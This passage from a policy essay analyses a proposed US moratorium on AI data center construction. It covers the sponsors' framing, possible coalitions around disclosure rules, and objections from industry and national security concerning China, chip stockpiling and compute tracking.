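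The climate condition probably loses the bill the most support. The parties are much further apart on climate change than on nearby data centers, so the bill ties an issue that crosses party lines to a partisan one. The Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence, which set no energy conditions, drew more than 50,000 signatures and what the AI Safety Newsletter described as a bipartisan coalition. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because signing a letter is much easier than voting for a bill.

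The sponsors' description of the danger has also changed. Sanders first called for a moratorium in December 2025, citing jobs and children's development (Davidson, 2025, *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium*). The March announcement opened with the safety of humanity. In June, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) replaced "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", but the House bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), kept the original phrase. Broad wording helps hold a coalition together, but it leaves unclear which harms the sponsors would insist on addressing if they had to bargain.

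Disclosure is a better basis for an alliance. Neighbors want to know how much power and water a site will use, utility regulators want to know which proposed sites are likely to be built, and AI safety researchers want to know where the large clusters are. All three groups could support the same reporting rule even if they disagree about what to do with the information.

### Objections from industry and national security

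The usual objection to any American slowdown is that China would catch up. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He would keep export controls on chips while limiting American models by capability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers learn from the outputs of American models and may steal their weights and algorithms, so they would have less to copy if those models were weaker.

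That answer is reasonable for a pause of a year or so, because Huawei's output is far behind NVIDIA's. It gets weaker with time, and the moratorium bill has no end date. The bill's export ban would also cut off allied countries, some of which might then buy from Huawei. But existing clusters would keep running, so the military would not lose the models it uses now.

AI companies also say that none of them can slow down alone. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that binds every company would solve this problem in principle, but a construction freeze would affect them very unequally. SpaceX would keep the largest cluster in the country, while Meta would have finished buildings in Louisiana that it could not fill with chips.

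Capability limits are open to a similar suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and argues against trusting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's later plan, unlike OpenAI's, partly answers this objection by giving an agency the power to regulate. The plan has little support on the right. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative *National Review*, Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

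Leicht objects to a pause for a different reason, that halting progress and restarting later in a worse position would be a blunder. Chips could pile up during a freeze and go into use all at once when it ended, but only if chipmakers kept producing them for customers who had nowhere to plug them in. They would not do that for long, particularly if exports were also banned.

The best argument for still considering electricity and permits when governing AI is that capability limits rely on tests, which can miss what a model can do, while a cluster is much harder to misjudge. An agency with the authority to block a training run would also have to know that the run was happening. Sites on the public grid are fairly easy to find. The hardest to track would be a site of 30 or 40 megawatts that generated its own power from gas, with no grid connection or public data on its exhaust.
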